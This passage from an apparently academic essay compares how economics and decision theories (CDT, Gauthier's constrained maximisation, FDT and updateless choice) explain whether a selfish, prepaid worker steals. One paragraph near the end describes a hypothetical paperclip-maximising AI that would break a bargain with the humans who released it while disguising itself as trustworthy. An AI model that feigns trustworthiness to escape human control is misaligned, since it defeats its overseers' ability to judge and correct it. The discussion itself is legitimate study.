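| Arrangement | What she gains by stealing | What he gains by cheating her |
|---|---|---|
| Wage in advance | 240 | 0 |
| Wage after the work | 140 | 100 |
| Wage in advance, bond of 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Wage after the work, bond of 140 | 0 | 240 |

Every row adds up to 240. Each unit the employer holds as security reduces her temptation by one unit and increases his by the same amount. If both are selfish CDT agents and they deal only once, no such arrangement removes the temptation. She also now has to predict whether he will return the security. If he keeps a bond of 240 after she has done the work, she ends with −180, so she should take the job only if she is more than 75 per cent confident that he will return it.

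Dickens and colleagues consider a rule that sends forfeited bonds to a third party, the Red Cross. The employer would then gain nothing directly from a false accusation, but he could still threaten the worker with one to make her work harder or accept lower pay. They ask whether readers would trust them with $10,000 if they could only give it to charity.

Pay that rises over a career is a less obvious kind of bond. In *Law Enforcement Malfeasance And The Compensation Of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) considered how a government might set an official's wages over two periods to deter bribe-taking. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that a worker on a rising scale in effect lends the firm part of her early earnings, and that the firm gains by dismissing her just before it has to repay her.

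An employer with a reputation to protect is less likely to keep an honest worker's bond. Suppose a firm makes 50 from each of an endless series of honest workers, one per period, and would never attract another applicant if it once kept a bond of 240. It returns the bond if it values each period's profit at least about 83 per cent as much as the previous period's. Shapiro and Stiglitz think reputation is only a partial remedy. Applicants often don't know a firm's record, and they can't tell which of its past dismissals were fair.

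Dickens and colleagues doubt that dishonest employers are the main reason bonds are rare, and put more weight on the law and morale. If dishonesty were the main reason, large, established firms could use their reputations to collect bonds and pay lower wages than small firms, but large firms seem to pay more.

English and American courts will not enforce a penalty for breach of contract that is larger than the loss the breach caused. In the hiring case, theft leaves the employer 350 worse off than honest work would, so a court might enforce a bond of up to 350. The employer needs a bond of 240/p to deter theft, and this stays below 350 only if he catches at least 69 per cent of thieves. If he catches fewer, a court would strike down any bond large enough to deter theft. Courts have generally not treated dismissal as a penalty, even when the worker loses more from it than the firm lost from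 her misconduct. This helps explain why firms rely on the threat of dismissal instead of bonds.

Dickens and colleagues suggest that demanding a bond hurts morale because it signals to workers that the firm distrusts them, and that people refuse to do many things under threat that they would do if asked. They suspect that this resistance limits the use of bonds more than anything else does. If so, employers already depend a good deal on workers being honest without being forced to be.

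### Repeated dealing and higher wages

A worker who hopes for more jobs has something to lose even if she posts no bond. Suppose she can have an endless series of jobs worth 60 each, and that a single theft ends the series. Let δ be her discount factor, the value to her now of one unit of payoff in the next job. Honest work is then worth

60 + 60δ + 60δ² + … = 60/(1 − δ).

Theft brings her 300 once. She stays honest if 60/(1 − δ) is at least 300, which means δ must be at least 0.8. At 0.9, a career of honest work is worth 600 to her, and at 0.7 it is worth 200.

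A low discount factor can come from impatience or from doubt about whether there will be another job. Someone who cares about later pay as much as present pay, but thinks each job has a one-in-five chance of being her last, has a δ of exactly 0.8. She needs a higher δ if employers miss some thefts, about 0.89 if they discover only half and about 0.98 if they discover one in ten.

Raising the advance wage makes no difference in the original case, but in a series of jobs a higher wage gives the worker more to lose. With δ at 0.7, a wage of 100 does not keep her honest but a wage of 143 does, and the employer still makes 7 on each job. If δ is below about 0.69, even a wage of 150, the whole value of her work, does not keep her honest.

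Economists call pay of this kind an efficiency wage. Shapiro and Stiglitz work out what happens when every firm offers one. If a worker who loses her job can immediately find another just as good, dismissal is no punishment, so each firm tries to pay more than the rest. As wages rise, firms hire fewer people, and dismissal becomes a punishment again because a dismissed worker risks unemployment. People without jobs would accept lower pay, but they "cannot make a credible promise not to shirk at such wages."

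The unemployed workers in this model are in much the same position as the selfish applicant. Firms turn them away because they can predict how these workers would behave at a lower wage. But all the workers in the model are alike, so those without jobs are just unlucky, whereas the employer in the hiring case refuses the applicant because of the kind of person she is.

Shapiro and Stiglitz also find that workers who are likely to leave soon need higher pay to stay honest. The extreme case is a worker who knows which job will be her last. Suppose she will have ten jobs. In the tenth she has no later job to lose, so she would steal, and an employer who foresees this doesn't hire her. That makes the ninth job the last one she can get, so she would steal there instead. The same reasoning applies to each earlier job, so nobody hires her at all.

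MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) state that if the law will not enforce part of an agreement, people will carry out that part only if both sides want to when the time comes. Repeated dealing can make a selfish worker and her employer want to, provided neither can foresee which dealing will be the last.

### Conscience as a cost of stealing

Everything in the bracket is multiplied by p, so none of it deters theft that cannot be detected. An employer who never notices the theft cannot keep a bond, call the police or warn the next employer. This is the usual objection to relying on incentives. Only guilt can still deter the worker. If she would suffer guilt worth 250, she gets 300 − 250 = 50 from stealing and 60 from working, so she can follow CDT and still work honestly when nobody is looking.

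Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need to trust one another. Parfit's stranded driver can't get a ride home because others can see from his face that he won't pay. If he had a conscience, they could see that he would pay, and he would get the ride.

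In Frank's model, honest people feel bad when they cheat, and dishonest people do not. Others can tell them apart by imperfect signals, such as a blush, but looking closely takes time and effort. Both kinds of people can therefore persist in the population.

In a simplified version using the hiring numbers, suppose an employer can pay 15 to check an applicant, and the check is always right. If a share h of applicants is honest, he expects 50h − 15 from each applicant he checks and 350h − 300 from each one he hires unchecked. These are equal when 95 per cent are honest. If more than 5 per cent are thieves, employers check and thieves find no work. If fewer are, checking costs more than it saves, so employers stop and thieves collect 300 each. Assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common. The two types are in balance when 5 per cent of applicants are thieves and employers check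 four applicants in five. A thief then has a one in five chance of being hired and expects 60, the same as an honest worker.

Living Economics, an educational website, also concludes from Frank's work that the success of honest people gives cheats something to exploit. In the simplified version, a conscience benefits an applicant only if enough other applicants have one. If fewer than 30 per cent are honest, checking doesn't pay for itself, so employers hire nobody and an honest applicant gets no more than a thief.

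An employer can't use wages to screen out thieves, because any wage that attracts honest applicants attracts thieves even more. Carlin and Gervais (2009), in *Work Ethic, Employment Contracts, and Firm Value*, reach a similar result for managers, some of whom work hard because they have promised to and some of whom shirk when they can. The firm can't profitably design a contract that only the conscientious will accept. Competition makes matters worse for a firm that relies on conscience. In the hiring case, a neighbouring employer who can watch his goods could offer a job worth 61, which would draw away the honest workers but not the thieves, who can still make 300 where they are.

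Friedman is more optimistic in *The Rational Bully*. Theft usually costs an employer more than the thief gains, because the employer also pays to guard against it. Friedman argues that if employers could read people's preferences on their foreheads, they would pay honest workers a premium larger than anything a thief could make. He thinks our preferences are in fact written there in "a somewhat blurry crayon," so employers can read them, but imperfectly.

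How well employers can judge an applicant's character is an empirical question. In Ethical Systems' interview *Featured Collaborator for January*, Frank appeals to a thought experiment in which people imagine they have lost an envelope containing $10,000 in cash and marked with their name and address. They then try to think of someone outside their family who would certainly return it. Most people can, and they usually name an old friend, although they have never seen what that friend does with untraceable cash. This is evidence that people are confident in their judgements of character, but it is weaker evidence that those judgements are right, and weaker still when they are about strangers at a job interview.

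In the same interview, Frank says that honesty also depends on enforcement. He says most Americans would pay their taxes even if they were unlikely to be caught evading them, but once they see others evading tax freely, they feel like "chumps" and stop. If he is right, the terms of the inequality are not independent. Some enforcement sustains guilt, while the heavy bonds that Dickens and colleagues discuss may weaken it by insulting people who would already feel guilty about stealing.

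A conscience might also work in a way that the inequality doesn't capture. If a worker weighs guilt against gain, and the guilt is as bad for him as losing 250, he will leave goods worth 200 alone but take goods worth 500. Carlin and Gervais instead treat virtue as a constraint, so a virtuous manager keeps his word and doesn't shirk, however much he would gain. He does consider the effort when he decides whether to accept the job. They report the same results under either assumption, but the difference matters a good deal to an employer with very valuable goods.

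### MacIntosh on changing one's preferences

Frank's model explains how honest people can prosper, but it gives no advice to a selfish applicant with an upcoming interview. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) advises such an applicant to change what she wants. He argues that this follows from the ordinary theory of rational choice, on which a rational person maximises her expected utility.

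He tests a set of preferences by asking whether having a different set would satisfy them better. The applicant's selfish preferences fail this test because if she came to prefer honest work to theft, she would get 60 instead of 0, which is better even by her current selfish standard. So she has a selfish reason to become less selfish. Once she has changed, working is the act she most prefers, and she needs no special theory of rationality to justify it.

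MacIntosh thinks she would change back after being hired if she had acquired only a disposition to work and still wanted what she wanted before. The reason she had for acquiring the disposition would then be a reason to drop it, because it had already got her the job. But if her preferences have changed and she now dislikes the idea of stealing, she has no wish to become someone who would steal. A preference that lapsed on the first day of work would have suited her old aims even better, but an employer who could read her preferences would also notice that it was going to lapse.

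Parfit would still call the agent's later honesty irrational by the standard of self-interest. MacIntosh avoids that conclusion because he judges the later act by the preferences she has when she performs it. On his account, she follows causal decision theory both at the interview and at work.

The argument may prove too much. MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) applies it to a nuclear power that wants only to minimise harm. The power can deter an attack only if it really intends to retaliate, but retaliating after an attack would only kill more people. MacIntosh concludes that the power should come to prefer retaliation, and that once it does, retaliating is rational. Anyone who accepts his defence of the honest worker must either accept this conclusion too or explain why the same reasoning doesn't support it. The worker's case is easier to accept partly because her new preference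 leads to useful work.

A more practical objection is that people cannot choose their preferences. Knowing that they would benefit from disliking theft does not make them dislike it, just as knowing that they would benefit from intending to drink Kavka's toxin does not produce the intention. The agent might come to dislike theft slowly, through the habits and indirect methods that the causal view already allows, but then MacIntosh's advice is only as good as those methods. People who have a conscience mostly did not acquire it to get a job. This does not count against Frank's model, which requires only that such people exist and that others can recognise them.

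### Whether the selfish worker's problem has been solved

Incentives can make a worker honest without making her less selfish. If the employer will probably catch her stealing, or if she expects a long enough series of jobs, honest work serves her own interests and he can safely hire her. The hiring problem remains only when theft is hard to detect or she knows the job is her last.

Conscience covers those cases, but it does so by changing the kind of worker the employer faces. The applicant in the hiring case cares only about her own gain, so she would not feel guilt worth 250. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), a critique of Frank, claims that emotions can commit people in assurance games, where each person wants to cooperate if the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. The hiring case supports part of this claim. Once guilt makes theft worth 50 to the worker and work 60, she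 is no longer tempted to steal, so it is misleading to say she has overcome temptation.

How much this matters depends on what the case is meant to show. If it is meant to show that followers of CDT are unemployable, the economists have a good answer. Many people dislike stealing, and they can follow CDT and still get hired. The applicant isn't hired because she is selfish and also follows CDT, so removing the selfishness is enough to make her employable.

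Critics of CDT can reply that this changes the subject. They stipulated a selfish worker to ask what someone with her aims should do once she has been paid and left alone with the goods. If a worker still has those aims, with no chance of detection and no guilt, the left side of the economists' inequality is zero, and she still steals.

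## The view that it is rational to act on a profitable disposition

David Gauthier thought that a worker who cares only about her own gain should do the work, even if nobody could catch her stealing and she would feel no guilt. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he distinguished external constraints, which change a person's options or what she can expect from them, from internal constraints, which change how she chooses among them. Bonds and penalties are external, and so is guilt on this definition, because it lowers the value of stealing. Gauthier wanted an internal constraint that a selfish person would have reason to accept even when stealing was still worth 300 to her and working was worth 60.

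In 1967 Gauthier wrote that someone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one, but by 1983 he believed he had found such a reason.

### From the disposition to the act

A selfish person who ends up poor, such as the applicant the employer rejects, can say that she always makes the best reply to what other people do, so their choices are to blame. Gauthier answers that her way of choosing affects which situations she gets into. She makes the most of her opportunities, but she has worse ones than someone other people can trust.

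He calls a person who always picks the act that is best for her a straightforward maximiser. The selfish follower of CDT is one. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people who are disposed to keep them, even when breaking one would pay, and otherwise looks after herself like anyone else. His argument has three steps:

1. Other people admit a constrained maximiser to profitable agreements from which they exclude a straightforward maximiser.
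2. Being constrained is therefore better for her, so it is rational for her to be disposed that way.
3. An act that expresses a rational disposition is itself rational.

A constrained worker who has just been paid got the job because of her disposition. The job is worth 60 to her, and without the disposition she would have had nothing. On Gauthier's view, the disposition is therefore rational, and so is the work that expresses it, even though she knows that by working she gives up 240. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, quotes him as saying that a constrained maximiser sticks to an agreement knowing that another act would bring her more.

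Gauthier imagines someone who knows that she will face a conflict of this kind only once in her life, so his argument does not rely on her reputation. He thinks she still has reason to become constrained if she and the others involved can read one another's dispositions. Her reason for making this change, which he calls "the egoist's last act as an egoist", is selfish, but afterwards she no longer chooses selfishly.

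### The calculation for translucent people

Whether constraint is profitable depends on how well people can detect it. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. He considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation u'', no cooperation u', and being exploited 0.

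Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet. In every other meeting, both sides get u'. A constrained maximiser can then expect

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

The second term is what she gains by cooperating with her own kind, and the third is what she loses to people who exploit her. A straightforward maximiser can expect

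u' + rq(1 − u'),

because he gains only when he meets a constrained maximiser and takes advantage of her. Comparing the two, constraint pays when

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

Suppose exploiting someone is worth 3, cooperating 2, not cooperating 1 and being exploited 0. Dividing by 3 puts these values on Gauthier's scale. The first term on the right of the inequality is then 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. With p at 90 per cent and q at 20 per cent, a constrained maximiser expects 1.35 in the original units and a straightforward maximiser expects 1.2. If q rises to 40 per cent, the constrained maximiser expects less than the straightforward one, 1.25 against 1.4. Constraint is also harder to justify when few others are constrained. If only one person in ten is, p must be more than eleven times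 q.

If people are fully transparent, p is 1 and q is 0, and constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers as long as there are other constrained maximisers to meet. But Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, observes that even this result compares only two dispositions, and a third might do better than both.

He also reports an objection to treating r as fixed. Gauthier says that people choosing whether to cooperate must consider how others will respond to them, yet he lets them choose their dispositions as if everyone else's were already settled. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but still concludes that it can be argued to hold only for a single actor who joins a population that follows simple rules. If everyone were choosing a disposition at once, nobody could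 treat r as fixed.

### How hiring differs

In the hiring case, only the worker can exploit the other party, because the employer pays in advance. Let p now be the chance that he hires a constrained applicant and q the chance that he hires a straightforward one. Dividing the worker's payoffs by 300 gives 1 for theft, 0.2 for honest work and 0 for not being hired. Since u' is 0, the second term of the formula is also 0, and constraint has the higher expected payoff when p/q is more than 1/0.2, or 5.

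The causal theorist uses this five-to-one ratio to decide whether binding is worthwhile. The two views agree about when an applicant should want to be honest, but disagree about whether she acts rationally when she then does the work.

The worker's calculation no longer contains r, so the objection about everyone choosing at once matters less. The employer does not have to adopt a special disposition, because hiring an honest worker is profitable for him. He still has to consider how many applicants are honest, since that affects how confident he can be that any one of them is honest.

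The worker also moves second, which removes a difficulty in defining constraint. Suppose that each of two people will cooperate only if she expects the other to. Mintoff points out that they may never cooperate, because their dispositions give neither of them grounds to expect it. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates only with other constrained maximisers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking instead for a readiness to return cooperation when moving second. The honest worker has this readiness, and she doesn't have to guess what the employer will do because he has already acted.

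But on Campbell's definition, a constrained maximiser cooperates only with people who share this readiness to cooperate. An employer who hires purely for profit might well cheat if he moved second. A worker who made her honesty depend on his would then rob him, and if he foresaw that, he would not hire her. The profitable disposition in the hiring case is therefore to work for any employer who has paid her, whatever he would do in her place.

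### Whether the act inherits the disposition's rationality

The causal theorist can accept everything so far and still say that the worker should steal. To avoid that conclusion, Gauthier needs the further claim that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle, which says that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that express them.

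Darwall thinks that Gauthier and Parfit disagree about this view because they start from different places. Parfit starts with an aim, that one's life go as well as possible, and uses it to judge acts and dispositions separately. A disposition can then be rational even if an act that results from it is not. Some consequentialists similarly think that a good person's character will sometimes lead her to do the wrong thing, even though having that character has better consequences overall. Gauthier starts with an ideal of the rational person and counts an act as rational if it follows a principle that would guide such a person.

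This difference matters for an objection that Parfit credits to Shelly Kagan. Gauthier originally started from the ordinary theory of self-interest and argued that, on this theory, we should replace it with his own. Kagan replied that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible, and that if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe.

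Darwall thinks Gauthier can avoid this objection by dropping the idea that anyone chooses the disposition. Gauthier's premise would then be that a fully rational person is constrained, whether or not she ever decided to be. But Darwall finds a tension in this version too. Gauthier calls the constrained person rational because she can expect to get more of what she wants. If getting what one wants is the standard for judging persons, it is hard to see why it should not also be the standard for judging acts, and by that standard the worker should steal.

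Parfit argues that a belief can be useful but false, so the principle could be false even if the worker does better by believing it. He imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that a rational act requires being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. Gauthier had himself imagined a demon who rewards beliefs about rationality, and had accepted that the rewarded beliefs could be false. Similarly, an employer who hires only applicants who think honest work is rational gives them a reason to want that belief, but doesn't make it true.

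MacIntosh raises a further problem about what the disposition is. It could be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the worker do the job against her present preferences. Then she isn't working voluntarily, and Gauthier wanted people to keep their agreements voluntarily. Or it could be a new preference for keeping agreements. Then she works because that is what she now most wants, and she isn't constraining herself. MacIntosh prefers the second reading, so he advises the applicant to change what she wants. That advice makes the work rational, but accepting it means giving up Gauthier's claim that a worker who would still prefer the 300 should forgo it.

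### Parfit's objection from pretence

Parfit objects to the first half of the argument, remarking that it would be more profitable to seem trustworthy than to be so. If he is right, constraint is not the best disposition for her to have, so her acts cannot inherit rationality from it.

Gauthier replied in the 1983 lectures that pretending is sometimes the rational policy, but not always, because other people may be too good at detecting it or the strain of keeping it up may be too great. In *Morals by Agreement* he relied on translucency. Later, as Parfit reports, he stopped claiming that we could not deceive others, and said that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely may outweigh the losses from keeping promises that one could have broken safely. Parfit asks what those benefits are if insincere promises work equally well. Peace of mind might be one, but he doubts that it is enough.

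Parfit seems right that Gauthier needs the earlier reply. That reply works against a perceptive employer, because a pretender doesn't get the job. But in general it works only above the five-to-one ratio, so on that reply, whether honest work is rational depends on how well employers judge character.

### Parfit's objection from ruinous threats

In his other main objection, Parfit grants that the disposition is profitable but denies that this makes it rational to act on it. He imagines an islander who has made himself ignore all threats and is then threatened with death over a coconut. Gauthier's argument seems to imply that the islander should let himself be killed. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion but later revised his principle to avoid it. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the principle, which can also be applied to the worker.

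| An act is rational if it expresses a disposition that... | The islander | The islander, if the disposition once saved his life | The paid worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) one reasonably expected to benefit from acquiring | Dies | Dies | Works |
| (B) one still has reason to think has made one's life go better | Gives up the coconut | Dies | Works |
| (C) it benefits one to have now | Gives up the coconut | Gives up the coconut | Steals |

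Gauthier moved from (A) to (B). This change deals with the original example, because the islander can see that his disposition has turned out badly. But if the disposition once saved his life, it has made his life better on the whole, so (B) still implies that he should die for the coconut.

Principle (C) gives the sensible answer for the islander in both cases, but it no longer supports the worker, because her honesty stops benefiting her once she has been hired. To get the results he wants, Gauthier would have to judge the worker by the past effects of her disposition on her, and the islander by the imminent effects of his disposition on him.

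A natural repair is to give the islander a more careful disposition, to ignore threats except when doing so would be disastrous. Gauthier rejected this repair, saying that the man could reasonably have expected any exception to make the disposition less useful. The same is true of the worker, since a perceptive employer will not hire someone who would be dishonest on her first day. Parfit adds that Gauthier could not allow exceptions for threats without also allowing them for promises.

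Gauthier argued similarly about nuclear deterrence. The philosopher David Lewis had argued that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier answered that calling an act irrational means saying that one should not do it, and that someone who accepts a policy cannot say this about the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are side-effects of that intention or disposition, like the honest worker's labour after she is hired.

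Another example is the man who takes a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats. Darwall suggests that Gauthier could agree with Parfit that the man's crazy acts are irrational, because they follow no recognisable principle of conduct. An honest worker does follow one, so the example would not count against her. This seems a better defence than the one Gauthier chose. According to Parfit, Gauthier insisted that the drugged man's acts were rational, and added that "rationality" was a technical term in their discussion. Parfit answers that he was using the word in its ordinary sense, and that Gauthier could not correct our ordinary ideas about rationality by giving the word a new meaning.

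Darwall's defence leaves the islander untouched, however. Ignoring threats is a perfectly recognisable principle, and it still leads him to his death.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen reached a conclusion like Gauthier's by considering plans. What he calls a resolute chooser settles on the best plan she can and carries it out because she settled on it, even if she would choose differently when facing the later decision afresh. A sophisticated chooser, by contrast, predicts what she will want at each later point and discards any plan she would not follow. The selfish follower of CDT is a sophisticated chooser. She discards the plan "get hired, then work" because she foresees that she would abandon it.

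If an employer can tell which applicants are resolute, a resolute applicant is hired and ends with 60. A sophisticated applicant gets nothing, or 35 if she can bind herself at a cost of 25. McClennen counts this in favour of resoluteness, since both applicants want the same thing and the resolute one gets more of it without paying to bind herself.

MacIntosh asks why a resolute agent should keep to her resolution if she would still prefer the larger gain. He also worries that, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the other person may not be resolute and may take advantage of her. Only the first worry applies to a worker who has already been paid.

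### Judging the whole plan

In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier proposed a test that separates promises from threats. On this test, someone partway through a plan should complete it if that will leave her better off than she would have been had she never adopted it, even if she would do better still by breaking off now and keeping what the plan has already brought her.

The worker passes this test because she ends with 60 if she does the work, whereas if she had never planned to work, she would not have been hired and would have ended with 0. The comparison leaves out the 300 she could get by stealing. By contrast, someone whose threat to set off a bomb has failed should drop it, because carrying it out would kill him and leave him worse off than if he had never made it. The test thus supports keeping promises but not pointless retaliation.

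This improves on calling every act that expresses a profitable disposition rational. But it resembles principle (B), and it may not be able to handle the case of the islander whose disposition has already saved his life. He will die if he ignores the threat, but without the disposition he would have died sooner.

The test also has the surprising result that the worker need not do the work if she learns that her employer would have hired anybody. Had she never planned to be honest, she would still have got the job and left with 300, so her plan now looks worse than not having adopted it. The test therefore supports honesty only towards employers who would otherwise have turned her away.

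### Disposition-based decision theory

Gauthier was mainly interested in agreements, but Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" turned the idea into a general rival to CDT. On his theory, roughly, the rational act in any situation is the one that would result from the most beneficial disposition to have for situations of that kind. In Newcomb's problem, being disposed to take one box leads the predictor to put in the million, so a follower of Fisher's theory takes one box. In the hiring case, being disposed to work leads a perceptive employer to hire the agent, so she works.

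Unlike FDT, the theory still relies on causation, but it considers the effects of having a disposition instead of those of an act. Fisher thought Gauthier's formulation had serious problems and tried to improve on it. His theory needs a way to decide which situations count as the same kind. If the worker's situation is "an employer has paid me in advance", the best disposition is to work, but if it is "an employer has paid me in advance and cannot tell honest people from thieves", the best disposition is to steal.

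## The view that the worker chooses a policy

Gauthier and Fisher ask which disposition would benefit the worker and then tell her to act on it. Followers of functional decision theory (FDT) give her much the same advice for a different reason. If the employer correctly worked out what she would do, he has already gone through the reasoning she is going through now and reached the same conclusion she will. On this view she is choosing a policy, a rule for every situation that might arise, and he hired her because of what he expected that policy to be.

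### What depends on a decision

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the theory in their paper *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and aims as input and gives an act as output. On their view, she should ask which output would have the best results, counting every place where someone computes the function.

Their opening example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people in separate rooms who reason in exactly the same way. Followers of CDT both defect, like the agent and its copy in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, and each gets $1,000. A follower of FDT thinks the same reasoning must reach the same conclusion in both rooms, so she and her twin both cooperate, and each gets $1,000,000.

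A predictor doesn't have to be a copy of the person it predicts. Two calculators of different design both give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, though neither affects the other. Someone who sees one answer can be nearly sure of the other, allowing for a small chance of a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link "subjunctive dependence". An employer is like the second calculator if he accurately works out what an applicant would do when left alone with the employer's goods.

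The lesion that causes both smoking and cancer contains no model of the smoker, so a follower of FDT ignores the correlation and smokes. To show that predictors differ from lesions, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a follower of CDT who can bind herself in advance. Before the predictor makes her forecast, she would gladly bind herself to take one box, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, even before the cancer spreads. The two problems must therefore differ in some way that matters. A causal theorist can accept this, because it leaves open what the agent should do once the forecast has been made.

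### Updateless choice

Subjunctive dependence alone is enough to make the worker honest while the employer's decision is still in a sealed envelope, because she does not know what he decided and can reason that his forecast matches her instruction. It is not enough once she has opened the envelope and knows that she has the job. If she then takes the job as settled and compares 300 for stealing with 60 for not stealing, she will steal, however closely his forecast followed her reasoning.

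To stay honest, she must also evaluate her options as if she had not yet learned his decision. This is updateless choice, which means choosing the policy that looked best before learning which situation one is in. It is separate from FDT, which concerns what varies with a decision, not the standpoint from which to add up the results. Yudkowsky and Soares's agents do both, so they leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see the million. The table assumes that the employer is a very good judge.

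| How the worker reasons | Decision still sealed | Already hired |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Steal | Steal |
| EDT | Work | Steal |
| Subjunctive dependence, taking the hire as settled | Work | Steal |
| Subjunctive dependence and updateless choice | Work | Work |

An updateless agent can use everything she learns in deciding what to do, though it may sound as if she ignores it. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects with a choice of sandwiches. Someone used to think she preferred avocado to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. She should obviously have the hummus, yet avocado is the better choice judged by her earlier beliefs. Abram Demski replied in a comment that the best policy, judged by those earlier beliefs, is to eat whichever one she turns out to like. Similarly, the updateless worker knows that she has the job, but she still gives weight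 to the possibility of rejection because her policy also bears on how likely that was.

An agent can choose updatelessly without accepting FDT's account of dependence. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a "policy-based" form of causal decision theory whose followers also ignore certain observations. Barnett accepts that this is counterintuitive, but considers it a virtue in an agent who needs to give reliable assurances, as the applicant does.

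### How accurate the employer must be

Suppose the employer hires exactly those applicants he predicts will be honest. Let a be his accuracy, the probability that he classifies an applicant correctly, whether she is honest or not. An applicant whose policy is to work gets the job with probability a and expects 60a. An applicant whose policy is to steal gets it only if he misjudges her, so she expects 300(1 − a). Honesty is the better policy when

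60a > 300(1 − a),

that is, when a is more than 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

| Employer's accuracy | Policy of working | Policy of stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 150 |
| 80% | 48 | 60 |
| 5/6 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 54 | 30 |
| 99% | 59.4 | 3 |

If the employer's predictions are 5/6 accurate, an honest applicant is five times as likely to get the job as a dishonest one. The causal theorist uses this ratio only before the interview, to decide whether binding herself to be honest is worth the trouble. A follower of FDT still uses it after she is hired, when she decides whether to steal.

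The accuracy at which honesty becomes the better policy rises with the value of the goods. If the goods are worth 50 instead of 200, theft brings 150 and the threshold is only 5/7. If they are worth 500, theft brings 600 and the threshold is 10/11, about 91 per cent. A follower of FDT could therefore be honest with one employer and rob another who judges people equally well but has more valuable goods.

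The calculation also assumes that the employer finds it worthwhile to act on his forecasts. He hires an applicant only if he is at least 6/7 confident that she is honest. If his forecasts are 90 per cent accurate, a forecast that she is honest gives him that much confidence only if at least 40 per cent of all applicants are honest. If fewer are, he hires nobody, and the applicant gets nothing whichever policy she chooses.

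### Employers who judge by school or accent

The threshold applies only if the employer's forecast depends on the applicant's decision procedure. Suppose he considers only her school, because its graduates are usually honest. If s is the chance that he hires someone with her schooling, working is worth 60s to her and stealing is worth 300s. Her policy doesn't affect s, so she steals. She would steal even if schooling predicted honesty better than a careful interview could.

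MacAskill raises this difficulty for Newcomb's problem. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or she might go by what people have done before. He thinks that most ways of predicting people involve nothing like running their reasoning, so a follower of FDT would take both boxes in most versions of the problem. Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill answers that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

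In the hiring case, accepting it seems right. The worker's old school has already got her the job, so honesty doesn't help her get it, and she gives up nothing by stealing. But her theft would surprise an employer who had heard that followers of FDT keep their word.

The employer would also be making a mistake if he hired people simply because they follow FDT. His decision would then depend on an applicant's theory rather than on what she will do, so she could steal without having risked the job. Some people who accept FDT have warned against expecting its followers to be friendly. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, a follower of FDT defects, because the rock will not change its move. An employer who hires everyone is like the rock, because his decision does not depend on whether the applicant will steal.

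The warning comes from a discussion of whether a powerful AI that wanted only to make paperclips would keep a bargain to share the universe with the humans who released it. It would have a reason to keep the bargain only if they could tell, before releasing it, whether it would. An AI that planned to betray them would try to look exactly like one that didn't. If the humans can tell only that about half of all AIs that look like this one would keep the bargain, this one loses nothing by breaking it. Likewise, an applicant who follows FDT loses nothing by stealing if the employer thinks only that such applicants are "probably fine".

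### Pragmatic FDT

An agent therefore needs some way to tell which predictors her policy matters to. Under pragmatic FDT, a variant that appeared in July 2026, she begins with the act that CDT recommends. Then she looks for parts of the world that seem to mirror her decision process, and works out which policy would be best if a change in her policy came with a matching change in them. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If no policy she finds this way beats CDT's act, she follows CDT.

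Suppose an applicant thinks there is a probability q that the employer's forecast exactly follows her policy, and that otherwise he would hire anybody. A policy of working brings her 60 in either case. A policy of stealing brings her nothing if the forecast follows her policy and 300 if it doesn't, so she expects 300(1 − q) from stealing. She should choose the policy of working if q is above 4/5.

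The proposer of pragmatic FDT thinks that against a merely shrewd human judge, the agent will usually take the selfish option, and the judge will usually predict this. A perceptive person's hunches are connected to how the agent decides, but only loosely. Ideally, the agent would convey that she is honest with anyone perceptive enough to see that she is, and selfish with everyone else. People who know each other well may be able to convey this, but strangers rarely can.

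If that is right, a selfish applicant who follows FDT often does no better with a human employer than one who follows CDT. The employer sees that she would steal, and she gets nothing. The claim is more convincing here than in Newcomb's problem. With the usual amounts of money, someone who thinks the forecast follows her choice should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. A shrewd human could surely be that accurate, so she could justify taking both boxes only if his hunches mostly track something other than her choice. In the hiring case, the employer must be right five times in six, and it is an open question how many employers are that accurate.

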